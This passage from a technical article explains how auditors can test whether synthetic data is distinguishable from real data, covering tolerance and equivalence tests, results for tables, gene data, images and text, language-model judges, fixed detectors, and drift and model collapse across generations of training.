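With enough data, the test has the opposite problem: it can detect differences too small to matter. A developer who has generated billions of words can easily supply ten million test examples. An accuracy of 0.501 is then more than six standard deviations above one half, so the auditor would almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. But she needs to know whether the difference is larger than she can accept.

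A *tolerance test* replaces the null hypothesis of equality with the hypothesis that the difference is no larger than a tolerance chosen in advance. In the version by Chen and Lei, the null hypothesis is that the best possible AUC exceeds one half by less than δ. They reject it if

(measured AUC − ½ − δ) / standard error > 1.645

Suppose the measured AUC is 0.540, with a standard error of 0.006. With δ = 0.02, the left side is 3.3, so the auditor can conclude that the difference exceeds her tolerance. Chen and Lei suggest also reporting the smallest tolerance that the test would not reject, which is 0.030 here. Readers can then apply their own standards, but an auditor who picks her tolerance after seeing that number could approve any dataset.

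*Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) builds a tolerance into a kernel test based on a rescaled version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With a tolerance of zero, it is an ordinary two-sample test, and in experiments it had more power on average than the standard MMD test with the same kernel.

If a tolerance test does not reject, the auditor still can't say that the difference is acceptably small, because she may have had too little data. To show that it is small, she needs an *equivalence test*, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance. This test rejects only when there is strong evidence that the difference is smaller, so a generator is less likely to pass when the sample is small.

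A 90% confidence interval for accuracy covers both tests, because each of its ends corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. Suppose the auditor has decided to accept an accuracy of up to 0.53:

| Test examples | Measured accuracy | 90% interval | Conclusion about this discriminator's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.52 | 0.473 to 0.567 | Could be at chance level or above the tolerance |
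| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.512 to 0.528 | Above chance but within the tolerance |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.542 to 0.558 | Above the tolerance |

An ordinary test would reject the null hypothesis only in the second case, even though the second dataset is the one with good evidence in its favour, at least as measured by this discriminator.

### Why a weak discriminator can't prove equivalence

The lower end of the interval is also a lower limit for the best possible accuracy and, as explained earlier, gives a lower limit for the total variation distance. The upper end limits only the accuracy of the discriminator that the auditor trained, and a better one might separate the samples easily. The same is true of the AUC, which is why Chen and Lei can use any discriminator to get a lower confidence limit for the true separation, but not an upper one.

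A tolerance test is therefore safe with a weak discriminator, though it may miss a large difference. In an equivalence test, a weak discriminator can lead to the false conclusion that the difference is within the tolerance, which is the error the test is supposed to prevent. On the mortgage data, a logistic regression without the combined term would have an accuracy of about 0.50. With 10,000 test examples, the interval would be about 0.492 to 0.508, well inside the tolerance, although the best discriminator has an accuracy of 0.75. More test examples would narrow the interval and make the false conclusion more convincing.

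The auditor can make a narrower claim, that no discriminator in a specified class can detect a difference larger than the tolerance. Chen and Lei describe this criterion for accepting a model, which comes from research on algorithmic fairness and is called *outcome indistinguishability*. For synthetic data, the class might be all decision trees with up to five splits. The auditor still has to find the best discriminator in the class, or at least show that more training data and other settings don't raise the accuracy.

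She can also measure how sensitive her procedure is by adding known faults to real data, as in the control comparison described earlier. Suppose it reliably detects scrambled diagnoses when they affect 5% of the records, but not when they affect 1%. If it finds nothing in the synthetic data, she has good reason to think that fewer than 5% of the records have that fault, but she has learned little about faults she did not try.

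Even with a perfect discriminator, a tolerance for overall accuracy can be too loose. An accuracy of 0.53 corresponds to a total variation distance of 0.06, so the synthetic data could omit an event that occurs in nearly 6% of real records and still be within the tolerance. Important events need their own tolerances, because the drug reaction, which occurs in only 1% of real records, could be missing without bringing accuracy close to the limit.

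For a single event, the auditor can at least prove equivalence, because she can compare the event's frequency in the two datasets without a discriminator. Proving equivalence takes much more data than detecting that the event is missing. Suppose the reaction occurs in exactly 1% of both distributions, and she wants to show that the two rates differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. For an 80% chance of success, she needs about 42,000 real records and as many synthetic ones, compared with 675 of each to detect that the reaction is missing.

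## How distinguishable is synthetic data from real data in practice?

In recent studies, classifiers have usually distinguished synthetic data from real data, but their scores range from barely above chance to perfect. Much of that range comes from the choice of classifier, which can change the result for the same records.

### Tables

Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026), in *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning*, synthesised network traffic records. Their real dataset had about 170,000 records and 88 columns, covering normal traffic and 43 kinds of attack. They trained eleven generators, kept the four that passed a preliminary check of columns and correlations, and tried two discriminators on each.

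| Generator | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN, a neural network trained against its own discriminator | 0.509 | 0.642 |
| Diffusion model built from decision trees | 0.528 | 0.651 |
| DistilGPT2, a small language model | 0.537 | 0.638 |
| PATE-CTGAN, a version of CTGAN with privacy protection | 0.632 | 1.000 |

On the same data, the random forest's AUC of 0.651 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.16, while logistic regression's 0.528 requires only 0.03. The first three generators would have looked almost perfect with logistic regression alone, because it mostly detects shifts in the averages, while a random forest can also use ranges and combinations of values.

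Some direct tests also missed the difference. A test of the averages and a permutation test based on MMD did not reject the null hypothesis for any of the first three generators. Several of the p-values were 0.99 or 1.00. Values this high should be rare if the null hypothesis is true, because a p-value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Either the synthetic records followed the real sample too closely, or the calculation was wrong. The test of averages even gave 0.99 for PATE-CTGAN, whose records the random forest identified perfectly.

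Most generators did much worse on gene-expression data. *Novel Knowledge-Guided Generative Methods for Synthetic Transcriptomic Data* (Panaccione, Mongardi and colleagues, 2026) trained six generators on 80% of a set of 1,127 breast cancer samples, each recording the activity of 197 genes, and compared their output with the other 20%. Each generator produced the same number of samples of each tumour subtype as the real test set, so a discriminator could not use differences in the mix of subtypes to tell them apart. For each generator, this gave about 450 real and synthetic samples combined, of which about 360 were used to train the discriminator and 90 to test it.

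| Generator | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| GAN | 100% | 100% |
| WGAN-GP | 100% | 100% |
| GM-GAN | 100% | 100% |
| BioGAN | 97% | 100% |
| GR-GAN | 92% | 100% |
| MK-TGAN | 62% | 76% |

The best generator, MK-TGAN, has known correlations between genes built into its network. Even so, the neural network classifier distinguished its output from real data with 76% accuracy on 90 test samples. The lower confidence limit on that accuracy is about 69%, which corresponds to a total variation distance of at least 0.37.

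GM-GAN's samples were perfectly detectable, although they looked realistic individually. By a nearest-neighbour measure, 97% of them fell within the region the real samples occupy. But only 30% of the real samples fell within the region GM-GAN's samples occupy, so the generator missed most of the variety in the data.

Census tables seem easier to imitate, although the evidence comes from logistic regression classifiers. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (Nasution, Eijkelboom and colleagues, 2025) compared six generators on seven datasets. Two of them, TabDDPM and TabSyn, are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into records by removing noise in steps. The other four use flow matching, which learns a velocity that carries the noise towards the data. The scores below are averages over 20 synthetic datasets, and a higher score means the synthetic data is harder to distinguish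 from real data.

| Dataset | Records | TabDDPM | TabSyn | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK census | 104,267 | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| Canada census | 32,149 | 0.056 | 0.844 | 0.877 |
| Fiji census | 84,323 | 0.038 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Rwanda census | 31,455 | 0.435 | 0.982 | 0.997 |
| Indonesia census | 177,429 | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| Adult (US census) | 48,842 | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.988 |
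| Churn (bank customers) | 10,000 | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

A flow-matching model had the best score on every dataset except Churn. Higher scores are better here, as in the researchers' evaluation code, although an appendix to the paper defines the score as the discriminator's accuracy, for which 0.5 would be ideal and 0.98 terrible. TabDDPM's results on the Fiji census confirm that the scores follow the code. It scored 0.038, and its column distributions were off by 51% on average, compared with 1% for TabSyn.

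A high score here means only that logistic regression found little difference between the real and synthetic data. It would barely detect the fractional education values that identified TabSyn's records as synthetic in the study by Kapar and colleagues, for example, because it responds to how large a number is and not to whether it is whole.

### Asking a language model

An auditor could also ask a language model whether the data look real instead of training a classifier. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) showed tables of 20 rows to two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Each model had to label the table real or synthetic, state its confidence and give reasons. In a second condition, the prompt also included summary statistics for the full dataset.

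The tables came from Adult, where categories are written as words, and from a 2018 US census dataset, where they are number codes. For comparison, the researchers ran an ordinary C2ST by training a logistic regression on 70% of the individual records and measuring its accuracy on the rest.

| Dataset | Generator | C2ST accuracy | Synthetic tables Gemini identified, table only | The same, with statistics |
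|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | CTGAN | 0.538 | 100% | 100% |
| Adult | TVAE | 0.725 | 100% | 100% |
| Adult | Gaussian copula | 0.510 | too few trials | too few trials |
| 2018 census | CTGAN | 0.566 | 100% | 0% |
| 2018 census | TVAE | 0.659 | 100% | 25% |
| 2018 census | Gaussian copula | 0.542 | 100% | 100% |

Gemini labelled all the real tables in these comparisons correctly. Llama could not distinguish real tables from synthetic ones. It labelled 98% of the Adult tables real and every table from the 2018 census synthetic. Its stated reasons for the census labels included features such as a few very high incomes, which the real data also have.

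The samples were tiny because 90.6% of the planned Adult trials failed, mostly when the researchers ran into usage quotas or the providers withdrew a model. (Slokom and colleagues put the plan at 3,600 trials. Three generators, two conditions and 200 trials each make 1,200 per judge, which fits three judges, not the two in the results.) Only 337 Adult verdicts remained, 50 of them from Gemini. Gemini judged 11 or 12 Adult tables for each generator and condition, real and synthetic together, so each percentage in the table rests on about five synthetic tables. Getting 12 out of 12 right across both kinds is good evidence that Gemini can beat chance, but its true accuracy could still be as low as 78%.

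Two people also judged the tables, giving 120 verdicts each. Each person saw their tables twice, first without the statistics and then with them, so the 240 verdicts cover at most 120 different tables. Slokom and colleagues scored every judge by the lower of two rates, the share of real tables it called real and the share of synthetic tables it called synthetic. The two people together scored 66%, and the better one was right 80% of the time.

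Both people noticed the same faults as Gemini. The Adult dataset records education twice, once in words and once as a number, and in the synthetic records the two often didn't match. CTGAN also listed people who had never married as husbands in 4.5% of its records.

Faults like these help explain how Gemini could classify CTGAN's tables perfectly when the C2ST was barely above chance. Suppose real records never contain a never-married husband. Checking for one would correctly identify a single record's source only about 52% of the time. But 60% of 20-row synthetic tables would contain at least one, so the same check would be right about 80% of the time on whole tables. Logistic regression was also the wrong classifier for this data, as it was for the mortgage data.

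The more basic difference is that a prompted judge does not learn from the two samples. It relies on prior knowledge of marriage, schooling or the Adult dataset, which is famous enough to have appeared in models' training data. If the synthetic data has a fault outside that knowledge, showing the judge another thousand tables will not help it detect the fault, whereas a trained discriminator would improve. A judge like Llama is right half the time on a balanced set of tables whatever the quality of the generator, so an auditor cannot infer anything about the data from its failure.

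A judge's verdicts can still form a valid test if the tables are independent and the judge cannot see the labels, because the number of correct verdicts then follows the same binomial distribution under the null hypothesis as any other classifier's. The condition with summary statistics probably breaks this independence, though. If the statistics describe the dataset the table came from, then every synthetic table from one generator comes with the same statistics, and a judge that relies on them will give the same answer each time. This may be why Gemini's results for CTGAN went from all correct to all incorrect.

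An auditor also can't turn the models' stated confidence into an AUC without first calibrating it, because their average confidence was 82% to 99% whether they were right or wrong. Slokom and colleagues also treat a low detection rate as evidence of privacy, but if a generator copied its training records, the copies would be very hard to detect and would provide no privacy.

### Images

In *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) tested diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. They trained five generators on between 30% and 100% of its 50,000 training images. For each generator, they trained a ResNet-18, an image-classification network, to distinguish generated images from real ones, and repeated this with five random seeds.

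The discriminator's accuracy was above 50% for all five generators and tended to fall as the generator's training set grew. Because the discriminator had the same design and settings each time, the trend probably reflects differences between the generators. These accuracies may understate how detectable the images are, since each discriminator trained for only 14 passes over the data and a longer run or a larger network might have been more accurate.

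The best evidence on more recent image generators is the study by Ristori and colleagues described earlier, in which discriminators trained on raw images learned each generator's artefacts.

### Text

Language models write differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the same prompts to several models and trained a classifier to name the source of each answer. The classifier's accuracy was very high and hardly fell when the words in each answer were shuffled, so most of the signal must come from word choice. For models trained further after pretraining, the first few tokens of an answer were enough to beat chance.

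That experiment included no human text, but its results still limit how closely both models can match human writing. The total variation distance between two models cannot exceed the sum of their distances from human writing. Suppose a classifier separates the answers of two models with a true accuracy of 95%, so the distance between them is at least 0.9. At least one of the models must then be at a distance of 0.45 or more from human answers to the same prompts. The best possible discriminator would distinguish that model's answers from human ones with at least 72.5% accuracy.

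In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) directly compared abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, now an old model. A pretrained network converted each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their test then counted how often a human abstract's nearest neighbours were also human, without training a discriminator. With 100 abstracts of each kind and one neighbour per abstract, chance alone would give a count of about 50. Most of the tests they tried, including this one, rarely missed the difference at moderate sample sizes. Their p-value formula did not control false alarms reliably on these embeddings, but computing the p-value by shuffling the labels kept the false alarm rate close to 5%.

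This test treats its two samples differently, so it matters which one the auditor uses as the reference. In simulations with up to 2,500 dimensions, it was very good at detecting a second sample that was more spread out than the reference sample. But a generator with too little variety produces a sample that is less spread out than the real data. In many dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a widely scattered real record is then usually a synthetic record closer to the centre. The count of real neighbours falls below the chance level, and the test can miss the problem because it rejects only when the count is high. The auditor can swap the samples and run the test again, with a stricter threshold to allow for the second attempt.

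### Fixed detectors and freshly trained discriminators

Commercial and academic detectors of machine-written text are also classifiers, but their developers train them once and then apply them to text from any source. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a RoBERTa detector on each of four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four to measure how well it worked on different text. IntelLabs contains peer reviews, FAID contains academic writing, and the other two cover a mixture of subjects. The table gives the AUC.

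| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | MAGE | FAID | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.785 | 0.752 |
| MAGE | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.718 | 0.787 |
| FAID | 0.949 | 0.551 | 0.997 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.995 | 0.605 | 0.920 | 0.976 |

The detectors were close to perfect on familiar data but sometimes barely better than chance on a new benchmark. Even a good AUC could be misleading. The MIRAGE detector had an AUC of 0.920 on FAID, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts, it caught only 4% of the machine-written ones.

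Shen and colleagues then trained detectors on nine of MAGE's ten subject areas and tested them on the tenth. The detectors gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. A developer checking a new kind of document with one of them could conclude that most of her real data was synthetic.

Extra training on labelled examples of unfamiliar text largely corrected the low accuracy on it. On FAID's task of classifying texts as human-written, machine-written or mixed, this training raised accuracy on essays from an unfamiliar subject area from 72.7% to 91.5%. When the generators were also unfamiliar, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 88.2%.

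In a C2ST, the auditor trains the discriminator on labelled examples from the two samples she wants to compare, so a poor result is much less likely to come from a change of subject or generator than with a fixed detector. However, she must know which of her examples are synthetic, and she must train the discriminator again for each new dataset. For documents of unknown origin, such as pages collected from the web, a fixed detector may be the only option.

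An auditor can also use a fixed detector in a two-sample test, as long as she runs it on the reference sample as well as the synthetic data. If it flags 60% of both, she has no evidence of a difference. As with any weak discriminator, its mistakes don't raise the test's false alarm rate. She doesn't need to set aside examples for training, so she can use all of them for the test. But the detector may have little power to detect the faults of a generator it wasn't trained on.

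### Which scores can be compared?

Two of these studies use the Adult dataset, but their figures can't be compared directly. Slokom and colleagues used 30,162 records and reported accuracies between 0.51 and 0.73, where lower is better for the generator. Nasution and colleagues used 48,842 records, different generators and a scale on which higher is better.

Converting every score to the same statistic would solve only part of the problem. The neural network used on the gene data was trained on about 360 samples. With ten times as many, it might well have detected MK-TGAN's output more than 76% of the time, even though the generator would be no worse. Similarly, tests on text embeddings can detect only the differences that the embedding preserves.

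The fairest comparisons are between generators in a single study, with the same real data, features, discriminator and number of training examples. Even then, the ranking can depend on which discriminator is used. Among the three better generators of network traffic, DistilGPT2 was the easiest to detect with logistic regression and the hardest with a random forest, although the gaps were small enough to be due to chance.

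To check how much a score depends on the amount of training data, an auditor can train the discriminator on a quarter of the examples, then half, then all of them. If accuracy is still rising at the end, the score depends partly on how much data she had. It still gives a valid lower bound on the total variation distance, provided she allows for sampling error, but she can't rank datasets by these bounds. The bounds of 0.37 for MK-TGAN's gene data and about 0.16 for the network traffic don't prove that the gene data are further from their real counterparts, because a better discriminator might raise the network traffic bound above 0.37.

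## Can drift build up across generations while each single test passes?

Drift can build up across generations even when each single test passes. If each model trains on the previous one's outputs, two neighbouring generations may be too similar for the test to tell apart, even when the hundredth generation is clearly different from the original data. The amount of drift depends on its cause and on whether the developer keeps the older data. The auditor's choice of comparison sample affects whether she notices it.

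### Where the drift comes from

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), in which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a language model on its own output for nine generations. When they prompted the last model with text about church architecture, it produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. They divided collapse into an early stage, when the model loses rare cases, and a late stage, when it confuses concepts and loses most of its variety. They traced the collapse to finite samples, limited models and imperfect training.

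A model trained on a finite sample also learns that sample's quirks. The averages it learns are slightly off, and it loses any category missing from the sample. Errors in the averages are random, so those from later generations partly cancel earlier ones, but a lost category seldom comes back unless new real data reintroduce it.

By contrast, when a model is too simple to fit the real data, the resulting error is large in the first generation and then stops growing. For example, if the real data have two peaks and the model is a single bell curve, the first generation merges the peaks, but the next bell curve can copy the first one exactly. An auditor would find this error by comparing the first generation with real data, but not by comparing later generations with each other.

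Imperfect training includes stopping too early and taking numerical shortcuts. If every generation is trained with the same shortcut, the errors point in the same direction and add up.

Selection also shifts the data in the same direction each generation. Developers often keep only the outputs they like best, or sample at settings that favour the most probable words. Suppose the data follow a bell curve, and before each round of training the developer discards the 5% of outputs that are more than two standard deviations from the mean. Even with unlimited data, each generation then has only 77% of the previous one's variance. The best possible discriminator could separate neighbouring generations with 53% accuracy. After ten generations, only 8% of the original variance is left, and the best possible discriminator could separate the outputs from the original data with 77% accuracy.

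### A hundred generations of a bell curve

Now suppose the drift is purely random. The original data follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each model is also a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The developer sets the first model's mean to the average of 1,000 real records and each later model's mean to the average of 1,000 outputs from the previous model, then discards those outputs. Each average has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, so one generation typically shifts the mean by about 0.032.

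If the means of two such distributions differ by δ, the best discriminator has its cut-off halfway between them, and its accuracy is Φ(δ/2). For a shift of 0.032, the accuracy is about 0.506. By the earlier power formula, the auditor needs roughly 39,000 test examples for 80% power at the 5% level. With 1,000, the test's power is about 11%, not much more than the 5% false alarm rate.

The shifts in different generations are independent, so their variances add. After 100 generations, the mean has a variance of 100/1,000, and its typical shift from the original is √0.1, or about 0.32. The best possible accuracy is then about 0.563, and roughly 400 test examples are enough to detect the shift. With 1,000 examples, the power is 99%.

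The result is different if the developer keeps all the data, real and synthetic, and estimates each new mean from the whole pool. The new batch of 1,000 outputs makes up half of the pool in the second generation, a third in the third, and so on, so generation k moves the mean by only about 0.032/k. The variance of the total shift is at most

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) / 1,000 = (π²/6) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0016

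so the typical shift stays below about 0.041, however many generations follow.

| Comparison | Typical shift | Best accuracy | Test examples for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring generations, data replaced | 0.032 | 0.506 | 39,000 |
| Generation 10 with the original, data replaced | 0.10 | 0.520 | 3,900 |
| Generation 100 with the original, data replaced | 0.32 | 0.563 | 400 |
| Any generation with the original, data pooled | below 0.041 | below 0.509 | more than 23,000 |

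These are typical figures, and a random walk can return toward its starting point. When the developer replaces the data, the mean at generation 100 is within 0.1 of where it started about a quarter of the time. Errors that always point the same way add up faster. A shift of 0.032 in one direction per generation reaches 0.32 after ten generations.

Real data also have more than one column. If 100 independent columns each drifted like this, the drift from a single generation would in principle be as easy to detect as the drift from 100 generations in one column, because the differences combine. But the discriminator would have to learn 100 tiny shifts from a limited training set, and it would probably fall well short of the best possible accuracy.

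Drift can build up even if every generation passes an equivalence test. Suppose each test limits the best possible accuracy to 0.53, which corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.06 from the previous generation. These distances can add up, and after 17 generations the limits sum to 1.02, which is above the largest possible distance of 1. So 17 valid passes put no limit on how far the data have moved from the original.

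### Replacing data and accumulating it

Much of the disagreement about model collapse concerns what happens to the old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with keeping it, using a linear regression model. Test error grew with the number of generations when each generation's data replaced the last, but soon levelled off when the data accumulated. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) later found the same contrast across a range of tasks, according to *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, a paper on simulated patients in medicine. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also noticed that researchers were discussing several different phenomena, including growing test error, the loss of all but a few modes, a collapse towards uniformity, and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models.

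The worked example held the variance at 1. If the developer estimates the variance too, it tends to shrink. The usual formula divides by the sample size, which makes the estimate 0.1% too low on average with 1,000 examples. If each generation's data replaces the last, the expected variance is therefore about 90% of the original after 100 generations and 37% after 1,000. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that the variance of a replaced dataset shrinks to zero unless each generation's sample grows faster than linearly with the number of generations. Keeping the old data avoids this, even though the pool grows only linearly.

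*Context Collapse* also shows that, under its assumptions, the distance from the original in a single chain settles at a finite value with probability 1. This qualifies some earlier proofs of collapse, which showed that the expected distance grows without limit. A few extreme chains can cause that growth in the average.

Neither policy describes the web very well, since new human writing keeps arriving there, mixed with unlabelled machine-written text. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) analysed this case for normal distributions in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*. In each generation, the developer adds a batch that is partly real and partly the current model's output, then estimates the mean and variance from everything collected so far, without knowing which records are real.

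If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its initial value. This agrees with the example above, where the error grows by a factor of at most π²/6, or about 1.64. If any fixed share of each batch is real, the error eventually falls to zero. This also happens if the real share shrinks towards zero slowly enough.

However, the error can take a very long time to fall. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, it falls at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor, but above one half it falls more slowly. To halve the squared error, the developer needs 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is. The error can also rise before it falls. In one of the paper's settings, which started with 20 real records and added batches of ten, the error first rose by 25% when 90% of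 each batch was synthetic.

Turgeman and Tirer then trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 images. Whenever each batch included some real images, every later generation's images were better than the first generation's, as measured by a standard distance between real and generated features. With no new real images, the generated images never improved, but they didn't get steadily worse either. When most of each batch was synthetic, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

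### When neighbouring generations become identical

A chain of models can also settle on the wrong distribution. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove that this happens to diffusion models even if every model learns its training data perfectly. These models generate images by removing noise step by step, and developers usually stop just short of the end because the calculations become unstable there. A little noise therefore remains in every image, and the next model learns it as part of the data and adds its own. Imperfect learning, the size of the steps and the starting noise add further errors.

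In their setting, each model trains on fresh real data combined with the previous model's outputs. The generated distribution converges to a mixture of smoothed copies of the real one. If half of the training data is fresh, half of this mixture is real data smoothed once, a quarter is real data smoothed twice, an eighth is real data smoothed three times, and so on. The distance to this limit then shrinks by at least 29% per generation, so at most about 3% of it is left after ten generations.

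From then on, a test between neighbouring generations will almost always pass, and correctly, because their distributions are nearly the same. But the limiting distribution differs from the real one except in one special case, so the data can stay wrong permanently.

Khelifa and colleagues also work out which features the chain loses. They break a distribution down into components, from coarse ones such as the mean to fine ones that describe separate peaks and tails. If f is the share of fresh data and t is the point at which the model stops removing noise, the share of a component of order m that survives in the limit is

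f × e^(−mt/2) / (1 − (1 − f) × e^(−mt/2))

With 10% fresh data and t = 0.01, for example, 95% of the mean (order 1) survives, compared with 66% of a component of order 10 and 13% of one of order 100. A discriminator that uses only coarse features may therefore miss most of the damage. Khelifa and colleagues propose stopping a little closer to the end in each generation, and they prove that this removes the accumulated smoothing in the long run if the other errors are absent.

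A simple count can also miss the disappearance of rare cases. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained chains of small models for six generations. Each model learned from 128 examples, a fixed number of them real and the rest from the previous model, with noise added to some of the synthetic ones. In an experiment with pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags after six generations, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had scattered the typical bags and pushed other images across the boundary into the bag category.

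Counting a rare event, as recommended in the earlier section on passing tests, would have missed this loss. To catch it, the auditor would have to count the typical examples separately or train a discriminator on the bags alone.

Zhang and colleagues also used single-generation experiments to predict how often a chain would lose more than half of the typical examples by the sixth generation. For nine of ten simple generators, their predictions were off by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed over time, the average error was 16 points. So an auditor may be able to forecast drift from one generation, but only if later generations make the same kind of error.

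### Which sample should the auditor compare with?

Comparing each generation with the one before shows whether the latest round of training changed anything. If a new filter or a bug in an export script altered the data, this comparison identifies the round in which it happened. Detecting a small change takes tens of thousands of test examples, but both samples are synthetic, so the auditor can get them easily if the developer has kept the old model or enough of its output.

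Comparing each generation with a fixed sample of the original data shows how far the data have moved in total. Real records are scarcer, but accumulated drift takes fewer of them to detect. At generation 100 in the worked example, about 200 real and 200 synthetic test examples would do, plus whatever the discriminator needs for training. This comparison can't show when the drift began, unless the auditor repeats it over several generations. (Repeated tests also produce more false alarms, which the next section deals with.)

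An auditor therefore needs both. She should set aside the original reference sample before the first generation, because it becomes useless for this purpose if a developer later trains on it. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* also recommends keeping a permanent set of real examples that no model ever trains on. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) similarly tests every generation on one held-out collection of human text.

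Even so, a difference from the original doesn't prove that synthetic data caused it, because a language model changes whenever its training continues, including on real text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) controls for this with a second chain, trained from the same starting model with the same procedure and number of tokens, but on fresh real text in each generation. An auditor could run a C2ST between the outputs of the two chains at the same generation. This doubles the training, so it suits research better than a routine audit.

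A fixed reference sample also goes out of date. Suppose a sample of bank transactions dates from before the bank introduced instant payments. A generator that accurately reproduces the bank's current transactions will fail a test against that sample, while one that has never produced an instant payment may pass. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* makes the same distinction in medicine, between changes in clinical practice, patients or diseases and drift that models cause by training on their own outputs.

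To separate the two, the auditor can collect a new reference sample and compare it with the old one to see how much the real data has changed. She then compares the synthetic data with the new sample. In the worked example, suppose the real mean has moved from 0 to 0.3 and the synthetic mean has moved with it. The best accuracy a classifier can reach in telling the synthetic data from the old reference is 0.56, about the same as after 100 generations of random drift. Against the new reference, it is 0.50.

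| Compare the synthetic data with | What a difference means | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The previous generation | The latest round changed the data | Slow drift, or a chain that has settled in the wrong place |
| The original reference | The data have moved since the start | Changes in the world that the generator should have followed |
| A new reference | The data don't match the world now | Faults that the new reference shares |
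| A matched chain trained on real data | Synthetic training data had an effect | Faults that both chains share |

A new reference collected from the web may contain machine-written text. If it has drifted in the same direction as the generator, the two will match. An auditor usually can't remove that text reliably, and *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies describe how collapse unfolds but give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. This is a good reason to keep the old reference even after it is out of date. The auditor can still use it to compare features that should not have changed, such as the variety of sentence structures, after matching the topics.

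### Other warning signals

Several recent studies track drift without a discriminator. Zhipeng Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, looked for signals that change before a model visibly fails. One is the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it concentrates it on a few. The other is how much the model's internal representation of those examples changes between generations. Both decrease as collapse approaches.

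Zhang trained five chains on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. He defined the warning as the point where entropy fell below half its initial value. If the entropy was ambiguous, he used the point where the change in representations shrank. He defined visible failure as a lasting rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, to more than five times its lowest value so far. The warning came before visible failure in all five chains, with medians of generation 4 for the warning and generation 6 for the failure.

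Detecting drift early matters because later generations are harder to repair. In one chain, Zhang briefly gave models from different generations extra training that included 0.5% real data. Afterwards, perplexity was 64 for the generation 2 model but 124 for the generation 8 model. Longer extra training with 10% real data brought perplexity to between 37 and 41 for all of them.

His experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, shows the limits of the signal:

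| Generation | Entropy | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real data | Perplexity, 10% real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without added real data, entropy fell from the start, while perplexity improved for two generations. But entropy first dropped below half its initial value at generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its low point. The warning counted as early only because the definition of visible failure was so lenient. With 10% real data, entropy also fell below half, at generation 2, but the chain recovered and ended with better perplexity than it started with. Under the TinyStories rule, this drop would have been a false alarm.

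The second signal could mislead an auditor who compares neighbouring generations. If the model changes less and less as it collapses, her discriminator's accuracy may fall towards 50%, which looks like an improvement.

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) measure the variety of a model's outputs. They use a fixed network to turn each output into an embedding of 384 numbers, then calculate the log-determinant of a matrix that summarises how the embeddings vary. The log-determinant is related to the volume that the embeddings fill, so it falls when the outputs become more alike. It also grows with the number of outputs, so they correct for sample size.

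The experiment started with 1,000 short passages of technical writing. In each of 50 generations, the previous model continued every passage, and the next model trained on a mixture of these continuations and the real text. The evaluation prompts and sampling settings stayed the same, so any change in the measure had to come from the model.

The log-determinant fell by 151 when training restarted from the original model each time, and by 1,537 when each generation continued from the last one's weights. In the second case, the decline was steepest after about generation 20. Spread evenly over 384 dimensions, the first drop is a loss of about a third of the variation in each dimension, and the second about 98%. A developer who keeps fine-tuning one model therefore risks losing more variation than one who restarts from the original model with new synthetic data.

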